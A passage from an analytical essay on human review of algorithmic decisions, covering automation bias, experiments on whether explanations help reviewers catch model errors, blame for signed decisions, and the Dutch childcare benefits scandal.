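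The default outcome, if the reviewer does nothing, also matters. The Polish category stood unless a clerk changed it. In the admissions office, no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone, so an officer could disagree with a score without overriding anything. The university described the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. Kentucky's judges, however, often departed from their default, perhaps because judges have more authority and job security than clerks.

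It is also easier to disagree with a score when doing so takes little effort and carries little risk. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to give a written reason to dismiss a report marked for mandatory investigation. Supervisors still did this for about a fifth of the marked children. A Douglas team worried that a supervisor might see a report's high score and reverse the team's decision to dismiss it. Someone in that position may find it safer to investigate, whatever they believe about the family.

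Finally, people need time to form a view. The twelve minutes spent in Douglas County are enough to read a report and argue about it. Cigna's doctors could not have done that in the roughly one second they spent on each denial.

None of these studies varied the default, the order of work or the time available while holding everything else constant. The settings also differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which factor matters most. In Kentucky, Virginia and the western county, the influence of the scores weakened over time, which is harder to explain with the laboratory findings. If long experience with a tool made people complacent, one would expect them to follow it more. Perhaps these professionals paid attention to the tool when it was new, then found that they rarely learned anything useful from it.

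### Whether ignoring a score counts as oversight

There is a reasonable case that human review works. One of its purposes is to stop an arbitrary feature of a model from determining someone's future. The years of data a university used to train its model have nothing to do with an applicant's merits, and the admissions officers seem to have largely kept that choice of data from affecting the result. In Allegheny, workers often investigated families whose scores were too low because of a software fault, and the later outcomes suggest they were right to. If they had followed the tool, more children would have gone without help.

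But an official who never looks at the score, or who decides by tossing a coin, will also be unaffected by which score is on the screen. The judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied often used their discretion, and most made worse decisions when they did. In Kentucky, discretion increased racial disparities. Discretion can also become harder to supervise. According to Lee and colleagues, Brayne and Christin observed a police department and a criminal court and found that new tools tended to push discretion into less visible parts of the organisation.

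A reviewer can catch most of a score's errors and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a score gives the right yes-or-no answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who ignores it is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the score is right. The reviewer will correctly decide 80 of the 100 cases that the score got wrong, but will wrongly decide the other 20, along with 180 of the 900 cases that the score got right. That makes 200 errors, twice as many as with the score alone.

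If the score were right in only 700 cases, using it alone would produce 300 errors, while the same reviewer would still make 200. The agency would then be better off with the reviewer, although the reviewer would disagree with the score more often, in 38 percent of cases instead of 26.

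## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Showing reviewers the reasons behind each score is the obvious way to help them tell which scores are wrong. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make models' outputs understandable to people, have developed many kinds of explanation for this purpose.

### Six explanations of one alert

Suppose a benefits agency's model flags a claimant for probable fraud. She has done nothing wrong, but the agency's database has attached another woman's payroll record to her file because the two share a name. A reviewer might see any of these explanations:

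| Kind of explanation | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Unreported wages added 41 points to the score, a recent change of address added 9, and long residence in the county took off 4 |
| Counterfactual | The model would not have flagged the claim if recorded wages had been below $300 a month |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier claimants with similar records, two of whom had hidden a job |
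| Confidence figure | An 87 percent chance of fraud |
| Written rationale | The claimant appears to have worked at a warehouse since March without reporting it |
| Underlying evidence | The payroll record, including the worker's date of birth |

Only the payroll record shows the mistake, because the date of birth on it is not the claimant's. The feature weights, the counterfactual and the rationale all point to the wages, so they might lead a careful reviewer to open the record. But they would look the same if the claimant really had hidden a job. The confidence figure doesn't show the reviewer where to look, though it may help them decide how long to spend on the case.

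### When people can see the formula

An agency could go further and use a model simple enough to show in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Some had a model with two features and others one with eight. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

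In the first experiment, participants estimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, since the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Participants who saw the model's weights had all the information they needed to notice this, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who didn't see them. The researchers had invented this apartment, so there was no true price to compare the estimates with. But participants who saw the weights also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

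Participants who saw the two-feature formula understood the model better, in that they predicted its output more accurately. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept its price.

A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they were shown the model, and seeing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them the harm again disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, so they looked less carefully at the apartment itself.

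The warning fits this account, but it also described what was odd about the apartment. An agency can't write such a warning for a fault it hasn't thought of, although a second model might pick out unusual cases automatically. The participants were also members of the public who were paid a flat fee, and an experienced estate agent would probably have noticed the bathrooms.

### Why better average accuracy can mislead

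Many earlier experiments had seemed to show that explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which people trying to identify fake reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have made them more accurate, whether or not they understood the explanations.

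Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that blindly agreeing with the AI would not make people more accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Participants who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

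On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure reached 89 percent, better than either alone. Adding the highlighted words gave 88 percent, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Although total accuracy stayed flat, explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, on both the beer reviews and the logic questions. The AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right and 8 wrong. If explanations lead someone to accept one more of the 42 right answers and one more of the 8 wrong ones, their total stays the same but they catch one fewer error. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were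 easy to see.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with these recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, which can happen when people doubt a recommendation but can't find the right answer themselves.

A trial that includes only correct advice cannot show whether explanations help reviewers catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one such trial and acknowledges that wrong advice might have different effects.

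### Clinicians with a biased model

Doctors might make better use of explanations than online volunteers do. In a trial published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the respiratory failure. They saw an ordinary model's predictions for three patients and systematically biased predictions for another three. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which showed the parts of the X-ray the model was using.

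Without any advice, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The table shows how the advice changed this, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the trial rules out a full recovery but not a worthwhile partial one.

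The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have alerted clinicians to the bias. Some clinicians may not have understood what the highlighting meant. Others may have understood it but still not known what was wrong with the patient, because knowing that a prediction relies on bone density doesn't tell a clinician whether the patient has pneumonia. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn the pattern.

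Image explanations added little to the accuracy doctors gained from a helpful model's predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 percent without AI to 87.7 percent with its prediction. Adding a map of the image areas that most affected the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

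### Written reasons

A language model can explain a recommendation in a paragraph, which most people find easier to read than a heat map. Lane and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested such explanations in a competition for ideas to improve global health equity. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners) judged 48 entries. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its reasons.

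The evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject an entry. Agreement depended on how persuasive the rationale was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria. But consistency is weak evidence that a recommendation is right when the same program wrote the whole rationale.

Both groups with AI help did better than the group without it. However, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press report on research with 228 evaluators, says explained recommendations may lead to worse decisions than unexplained ones. It says the evaluators went against an expert panel and passed up promising ideas. The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but nobody yet knows which ideas would have worked, so the evaluators may have been right in some of these cases.

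*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive the written explanations were. This made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people with any of the explanations were about as accurate as people who saw only the prediction. There was evidence that the explanations made people rely on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found on two of their tasks.

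Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế* describes a skin disease study by researchers at MIT, Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere. Lay people judged whether a mole might be cancerous, and every form of AI help made them more accurate, mainly because they followed it. When the AI was wrong, a language model's explanation made them more likely to accept the mistake and more confident in it. Vague explanations were sometimes more convincing. Primary care doctors were less affected by wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone. But the doctors had the harder task of listing diseases that could explain a skin condition, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

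### Making the answer cheap to check

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets people check for themselves whether the answer is correct.

They give the example of a maze. If an AI says only that a path to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or search the whole maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are like this. Finding out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each border once.

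Highlighted words in a beer review don't let a person check the AI's answer, because the person can see that the highlighted sentence is positive and still not know whether the whole review is. Fok and Weld describe two ways in which such explanations fail. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so nothing looks wrong. Or it may give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who notices this might reject the answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch. The clinicians who saw bone density highlighted were also given a bad reason, but in their case the biased predictions were often wrong too.

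Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people do this. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of those, and in those three they also did so without explanations. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the experiments had been published, and knowing the result may make it easier to see why an explanation was or wasn't checkable.

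Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly by varying how much work it took to check the AI's answer. In five studies with 731 people, participants chose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

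On small and medium mazes, an explanation drawn as a path through the maze made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. They could solve a small maze about as easily as they could check the path. On the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people with the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") were tedious to follow and no better than having no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

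In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, and the result is somewhat artificial because a system that can detect its own illegal move could reject the answer without a human reviewer. The other drawn paths were also unrealistically helpful, because the researchers had made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A real fraud model's mistakes would not reliably come with one.

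Risk scores also fit the rule badly because reviewers can't verify a prediction. However clear the explanation, nobody at a child welfare hotline can verify that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. The reviewer can only check the facts behind the score, such as whether an arrest record belongs to the right parent. Even finding an error in those facts doesn't prove the score wrong. If the payroll record belongs to another woman, the main reason to suspect the claimant is gone, but that doesn't prove she reported everything.

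### A logic test in 2026

Written arguments about logic questions are partly checkable, since a reader can compare each step with the question. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from them, but a newer experiment did. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people LSAT questions with an AI's answer and different kinds of support:

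| Support | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60 percent of the questions, so people who saw only its answers would have scored higher by copying all of them. With the language model's explanations, people beat the AI by about 12 points. They agreed with it more often when it was right and caught more of its errors, as explanations are meant to help them do, but they still failed to correct more than half of the errors.

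In a contrary result from the same paper, people elsewhere in these studies recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI's errors with an explanation and 37.5 percent with a confidence figure, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The paper was originally titled *The Persuasion Paradox*. The August 2026 revision changed the title and reported that the differences in recovery between the kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Its new abstract concludes that no single kind of support works everywhere, which seems right.

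Even a checkable explanation helps only the reviewers who look at it. In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, described in Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), people acting as loan officers reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an AI rated one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation could have shown whether race or gender played a part. They skipped it more often when their bonus depended on repayment. A larger bonus made people more careful in the maze study, but that bonus was for spotting the AI's errors. A bonus for repayment rewards people for following a model that predicts repayment well, even if the model discriminates.

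### Whether the reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports how the model produced its output. The weights in the apartment experiment were faithful because they were the model. Explanations of more complicated models are usually not entirely faithful. A common method fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to the one under review, and this approximation may be poor. A written rationale can be even less faithful, because a language model may have written it from the score and the file without access to how the score was produced.

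*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes several such systems, including one that writes reasons after being given the decision and one tuned to sound plausible. It suggests testing whether explanations hold up when someone withholds or swaps the outcome. The benefits agency could give its rationale writer the claimant's file with a low score instead of a high one. If the program then wrote an equally convincing account of why she was honest, its first account would tell the reviewer very little about the scoring model. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still leave out whatever decided the answer.

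Fok and Weld argue that, in a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. They compare an unfaithful explanation to the justification a person works out after solving a problem by intuition. Others can check the justification even though it isn't how the person found the answer. Similarly, a rationale that leads the reviewer to a genuine payroll record is useful even if the model reacted to the claimant's address. But a reviewer who keeps approving such cases will never discover that the agency is choosing whom to investigate by neighbourhood. Faithfulness also matters more when the reviewer can't check the answer and has to judge the case by the quality of the reasons.

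The reasons people give for their decisions can be unfaithful too. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. When they later had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Their choices weren't necessarily mistakes, since both options were defensible, but anyone reading their justifications would have had little idea how much the agent had influenced them. A reviewer's written reasons for a sign-off could mislead a supervisor in the same way.

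### Accuracy or understanding

If explanations so often fail to help reviewers, an agency might do better to focus on making the score accurate. The philosopher Alex John London holds that validated accuracy can justify relying on an opaque tool. Medicine already accepts something similar, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. On this view, a patient should care more about whether a tool has worked in careful tests than whether the doctor can explain it.

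The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which people can understand directly, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Such an explanation only approximates the model, so it can be wrong about the model in the case where someone needs it. An interpretable model is also not always much less accurate. In the apartment experiments, the formula with two features was almost as accurate as the one with eight.

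A well-known medical case poses a problem for London's view. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often in the training data because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The model could still have looked accurate when tested on similar past records, since they would show the same pattern. London could fairly answer that this isn't proper validation, and that the hospital should test what happens to patients when doctors act on the predictions. But such a trial could harm patients before it exposed the fault, while someone who could read the model might have spotted it beforehand.

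Someone who examines a whole model for days is much more likely to find its flaws than a reviewer who has a few minutes for each case. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives another example, a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. Close examination showed that it treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die, so its predictions could go wrong if the pattern of visits changed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the visible weights to work out which apartments their model would get wrong, although participants who saw the same weights were misled. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against Rudin. They suggest that seeing how a model works does little to help someone review a single case, but it may still greatly help the people who decide whether to use the model at all.

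The person affected can also use an explanation, whether or not the law entitles them to one. If the agency tells the benefits claimant that it suspects her because of a warehouse job she never had, she can say so and ask to see the record. The reviewer may have found the same explanation convincing. But to help her appeal, the explanation has to be faithful to how the model produced the score. If the model actually flagged her for changing address, she could disprove the warehouse job and still have the same score.

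## Who is responsible for a signed decision

Suppose the reviewer in the benefits example doesn't notice that the payroll record belongs to another woman. The reviewer signs, and the agency stops the claimant's payments. Only the reviewer's name is on the decision, but several other people contributed to the mistake. Someone attached the wrong record to the claimant's file, someone chose a model that relies on those records, and a manager decided how long each review could take.

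The signature shows the claimant whom to ask for reasons. It does not mean the signer is to blame, although it seems to. A new minister, for example, may have to answer to parliament for a predecessor's mistake without being to blame for it. People usually blame someone only if that person could have known better and acted differently, and a signature does not prove that the signer could have done either.

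### Blame for the person nearest the failure

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks. Newspapers still blamed the accident on human error.

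Elish doesn't think the human operator always gets the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the press began covering the story. The blame fell on the machine and its manufacturer.

This contrast suggests that the reviewers most exposed to blame are those who could open the whole file but had only six minutes to read it and no idea why the score was high. In hindsight, they will look like people who should have noticed the problem, whereas a reviewer who sees only a score has an obvious excuse.

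Courts don't always blame the person at the controls. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model. In May 2026, almost seventeen years after the crash, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict doesn't contradict Elish, who was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability.

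Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society. She objects that "human error" nearly always refers to the operator's error, although designers and managers are human too.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green examines 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot correct an algorithm's mistakes. If so, requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look safe without making it safe, and gives the people who chose the tool someone else to blame when it causes harm.

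The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed out its limitations, the service said it was only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But he also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible than the detective, because they put the system into use.

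The detective still seems to deserve some blame, because anyone who compared the faces could have seen the mistake. Responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so blaming the detective need not excuse the chief, but Green argues that in practice it often does. He also claims that oversight rules would weaken leaders' accountability even if human review worked reliably. This claim is less convincing, because a leader who adopts an imperfect tool and employs reviewers who reliably catch its errors has taken reasonable care.

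Green concludes that if an agency trusts a tool so little that it counts on frequent overrides, it should improve the tool or stop using it. That is good advice when the tool is inaccurate, but it works less well when the tool lacks information that only a person can collect, such as what a caller tells a child welfare hotline. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny workers overrode many of their tool's errors, but he treats this as an exception.

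### Someone to appeal to

One reply to Green is that people need a named decision-maker even if review catches few errors. A claimant who has lost her benefits needs somebody who can tell her why, look at new evidence and restore the payments. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) adds that handing high-stakes decisions to AI weakens people's sense of responsibility for their communities and risks degrading human dignity.

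Green could accept most of this, since he mainly objects to treating oversight as a cure for bad tools. But he points out that a right to ask for human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to exercise it.

The person who hears the appeal doesn't have to be the person who signed the decision. A different official may be better, because the signer has a reason to defend the original decision. The claimant needs an official with the authority to reverse the decision and enough information to judge it, and knowing who signed doesn't ensure that she gets one.

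### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authorities pay parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and work out the exact entitlement afterwards. In 2013, they began using a model to pick out applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked.

The designers compared correct and incorrect past applications and drew up several dozen risk factors. Each factor an application matched added points to its risk score. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant for manual review.

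The civil servant could label the applicant a fraudster over any error, however small, but received no information about why the score was high. The authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected it, before the civil servant reviewed the case.

The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because a signature was missing from a childcare contract. If someone with a fraud label owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the family lost the right to repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

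The reviewer's signature covered only part of this. A fair division of responsibility might look like this:

| Question | Who settled it | Could the reviewer answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an error in the application? | The reviewer | Yes |
| Is the error evidence of fraud? | The reviewer | Yes |
| Should foreign citizenship raise the score? | The model's designers and their managers | No |
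| Should payments stop before the review? | The tax authorities | No |
| Does a debt above €3,000 imply intent or gross negligence? | The tax authorities | No |
| Should parents learn what was missing? | The tax authorities, who consistently refused | Only if staff were free to tell them |

A reviewer who called a missing signature fraud when nothing in the file suggested dishonesty could have known better without any explanation of the score. The discrimination was much harder to see. Even a reviewer who treated every file identically would have punished non-citizens more often, because a Dutch citizen who made the same mistake was more likely to get a low score and be approved automatically. The reviewer never saw the automatically approved files, so could not compare them with the files sent for review.

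Telling reviewers the reasons for each score might have exposed the use of citizenship, but it would not have changed the rules on repayment. The tax authorities also had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself, which gave them a reason to keep accusing people. Amnesty International is a campaigning organisation, but its account of the scoring is based largely on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, and it doesn't attribute all of the harm to the model. The government disputed one part of this account, arguing that checking for Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but this is hard to accept because the result of the check affected the score.

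Some civil servants did more than sign what the model gave them. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They found these applicants by searching a database, so they could not blame an opaque score.

In this case, the front-line staff did not take all of the blame. The whole Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary committee's investigation. Like the Therac-25 accidents, the scandal emerged slowly, which gave investigators time to look beyond the last person to handle each file. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused of fraud, but later in 2021 some still faced a wait of years for the money.

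### Failing to look and failing to act

Reviewers can follow a wrong score in ways that deserve different kinds of blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without looking at the available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway.

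Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a kind of negligence. The person may mean no harm but has not taken the care the job requires. Strong bias is deference, because the person treats the system's judgment as more authoritative than their own. Jovchevski and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of having a human reviewer. In high-stakes decisions, a reviewer should be able to justify the decision with reasons about the case. If they saw evidence against the system's judgment, they need a better reason for accepting it than that the system is usually right.

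Both charges depend on the evidence being accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise for the role, making a proper effort, could recognise that it contradicts the system. They exclude evidence that would take unreasonable time or effort to reach, for example because of the workload or a badly designed screen. By this standard, a Dutch reviewer who ignored an innocent explanation in the file showed automation bias, but one who failed to notice the effect of citizenship did not.

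Strong bias may not always be a fault. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, they adopted an AI answer that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates, but in the other 38 the experts gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 as strong bias. But an expert who was unsure, and had good reason to think the AI was more accurate, might have deferred sensibly and been unlucky.

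In one example, a loan officer thinks that an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but the AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI learned from data with few such applicants, but defers to it because it has usually been right. The officer is at fault, even if unsure, because they had a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case.

But the example depends on the officer knowing where the AI is weak. A reviewer with an opaque score usually doesn't know this, so some of the blame for deferring to the score shifts from the reviewer to the institution that withheld the information.

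People sometimes defer to AI against their own judgment. Klingbeil and colleagues had people decide, in a game, whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as AI-generated. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. In Skitka's flight simulator study, however, the errors seemed to come mainly from failing to check.

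### When following the score is safer for the reviewer

Reviewers may also follow a score to protect themselves. Many institutions ask people to justify overriding a score but not approving it, as Allegheny does for reports marked for mandatory investigation.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that wrongly approving a recommendation and wrongly overriding one do equal harm to the public. The reviewer should then override whenever the score is more likely to be wrong than right. But suppose that approving a wrong recommendation costs the reviewer only 1 unit of trouble, because the score shares the blame, while overriding a correct one costs 4. Writing the justification costs another 0.2, whatever happens. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, overriding is safer for the reviewer only when

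*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4 + 0.2

which means that *p* must be above 84 percent. A reviewer who is 80 percent sure that the score is wrong will do better to approve it. Abolishing the paperwork would lower the threshold only to 80 percent, because most of the pressure in this example comes from the unequal blame.

There is some evidence of this pressure. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider tools like COMPAS particularly reliable but still preferred to use them, because this reduced their personal and professional risk. They also describe NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers, and some could lose their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues don't call this automation bias, since the people using the system may not trust it at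 all. Training them to be more sceptical would therefore do little good.

A 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer suggests that doctors have some reason to worry. Acting as mock jurors, 2,000 US adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

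Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a similar problem for radiologists in 2025. When a radiologist had missed an abnormality, their mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this might order further tests after every alert, including the many false ones. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence.

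Requiring reasons for overrides is better justified as a way to discourage bad ones than as a way to protect the tool. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang made decisions worse by overriding, and having to explain themselves might have stopped some of them. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Pressure on reviewers can also lead them to go against the score, as when a caseworker investigates a low-scoring family for fear of a tragedy. Which way the pressure pushes them depends on which mistakes come to light and whom people blame for them.

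### Which kinds of accountability make people check

Holding reviewers accountable might still make them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 by making people accountable for different parts of their work with an automated aid. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, people accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable only for tracking, the task of staying on a moving target, did not.

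People put their effort into whatever they expect to answer for, so an agency that holds reviewers accountable for clearing the queue on time should not expect them to check more evidence.

The results were less encouraging for professional pilots, whose performance did not change significantly when Mosier and colleagues made them accountable. Pilots already know that lives depend on them, so a researcher's instructions may have added little to their sense of accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this comes from an after-the-fact analysis, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

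A required signature resembles the accountability that the researchers imposed on the pilots, so it may not change experienced professionals' habits much. It also creates less immediate pressure, because participants in an experiment expect someone to look at their results soon, while a reviewer who signs a wrong decision may not hear about it for years, if ever.

### Tracking and tracing

If the reviewer often cannot answer for the whole decision, somebody else must. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant the conditions to apply more widely.

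The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. One test is whether the decision would change if a morally important fact were different. In the Dutch case, it should have mattered whether a parent had lied or merely forgotten a signature. Under the repayment rules it often did not, so the system failed the condition even though a person reviewed the file.

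The tracking condition leaves room for disagreement about which reasons are relevant. The Dutch system responded quite well to the authorities' wish to recover money. Calling that a failure of control requires the separate moral judgment that fairness to parents should have counted for more.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others can justly hold them responsible for those effects.

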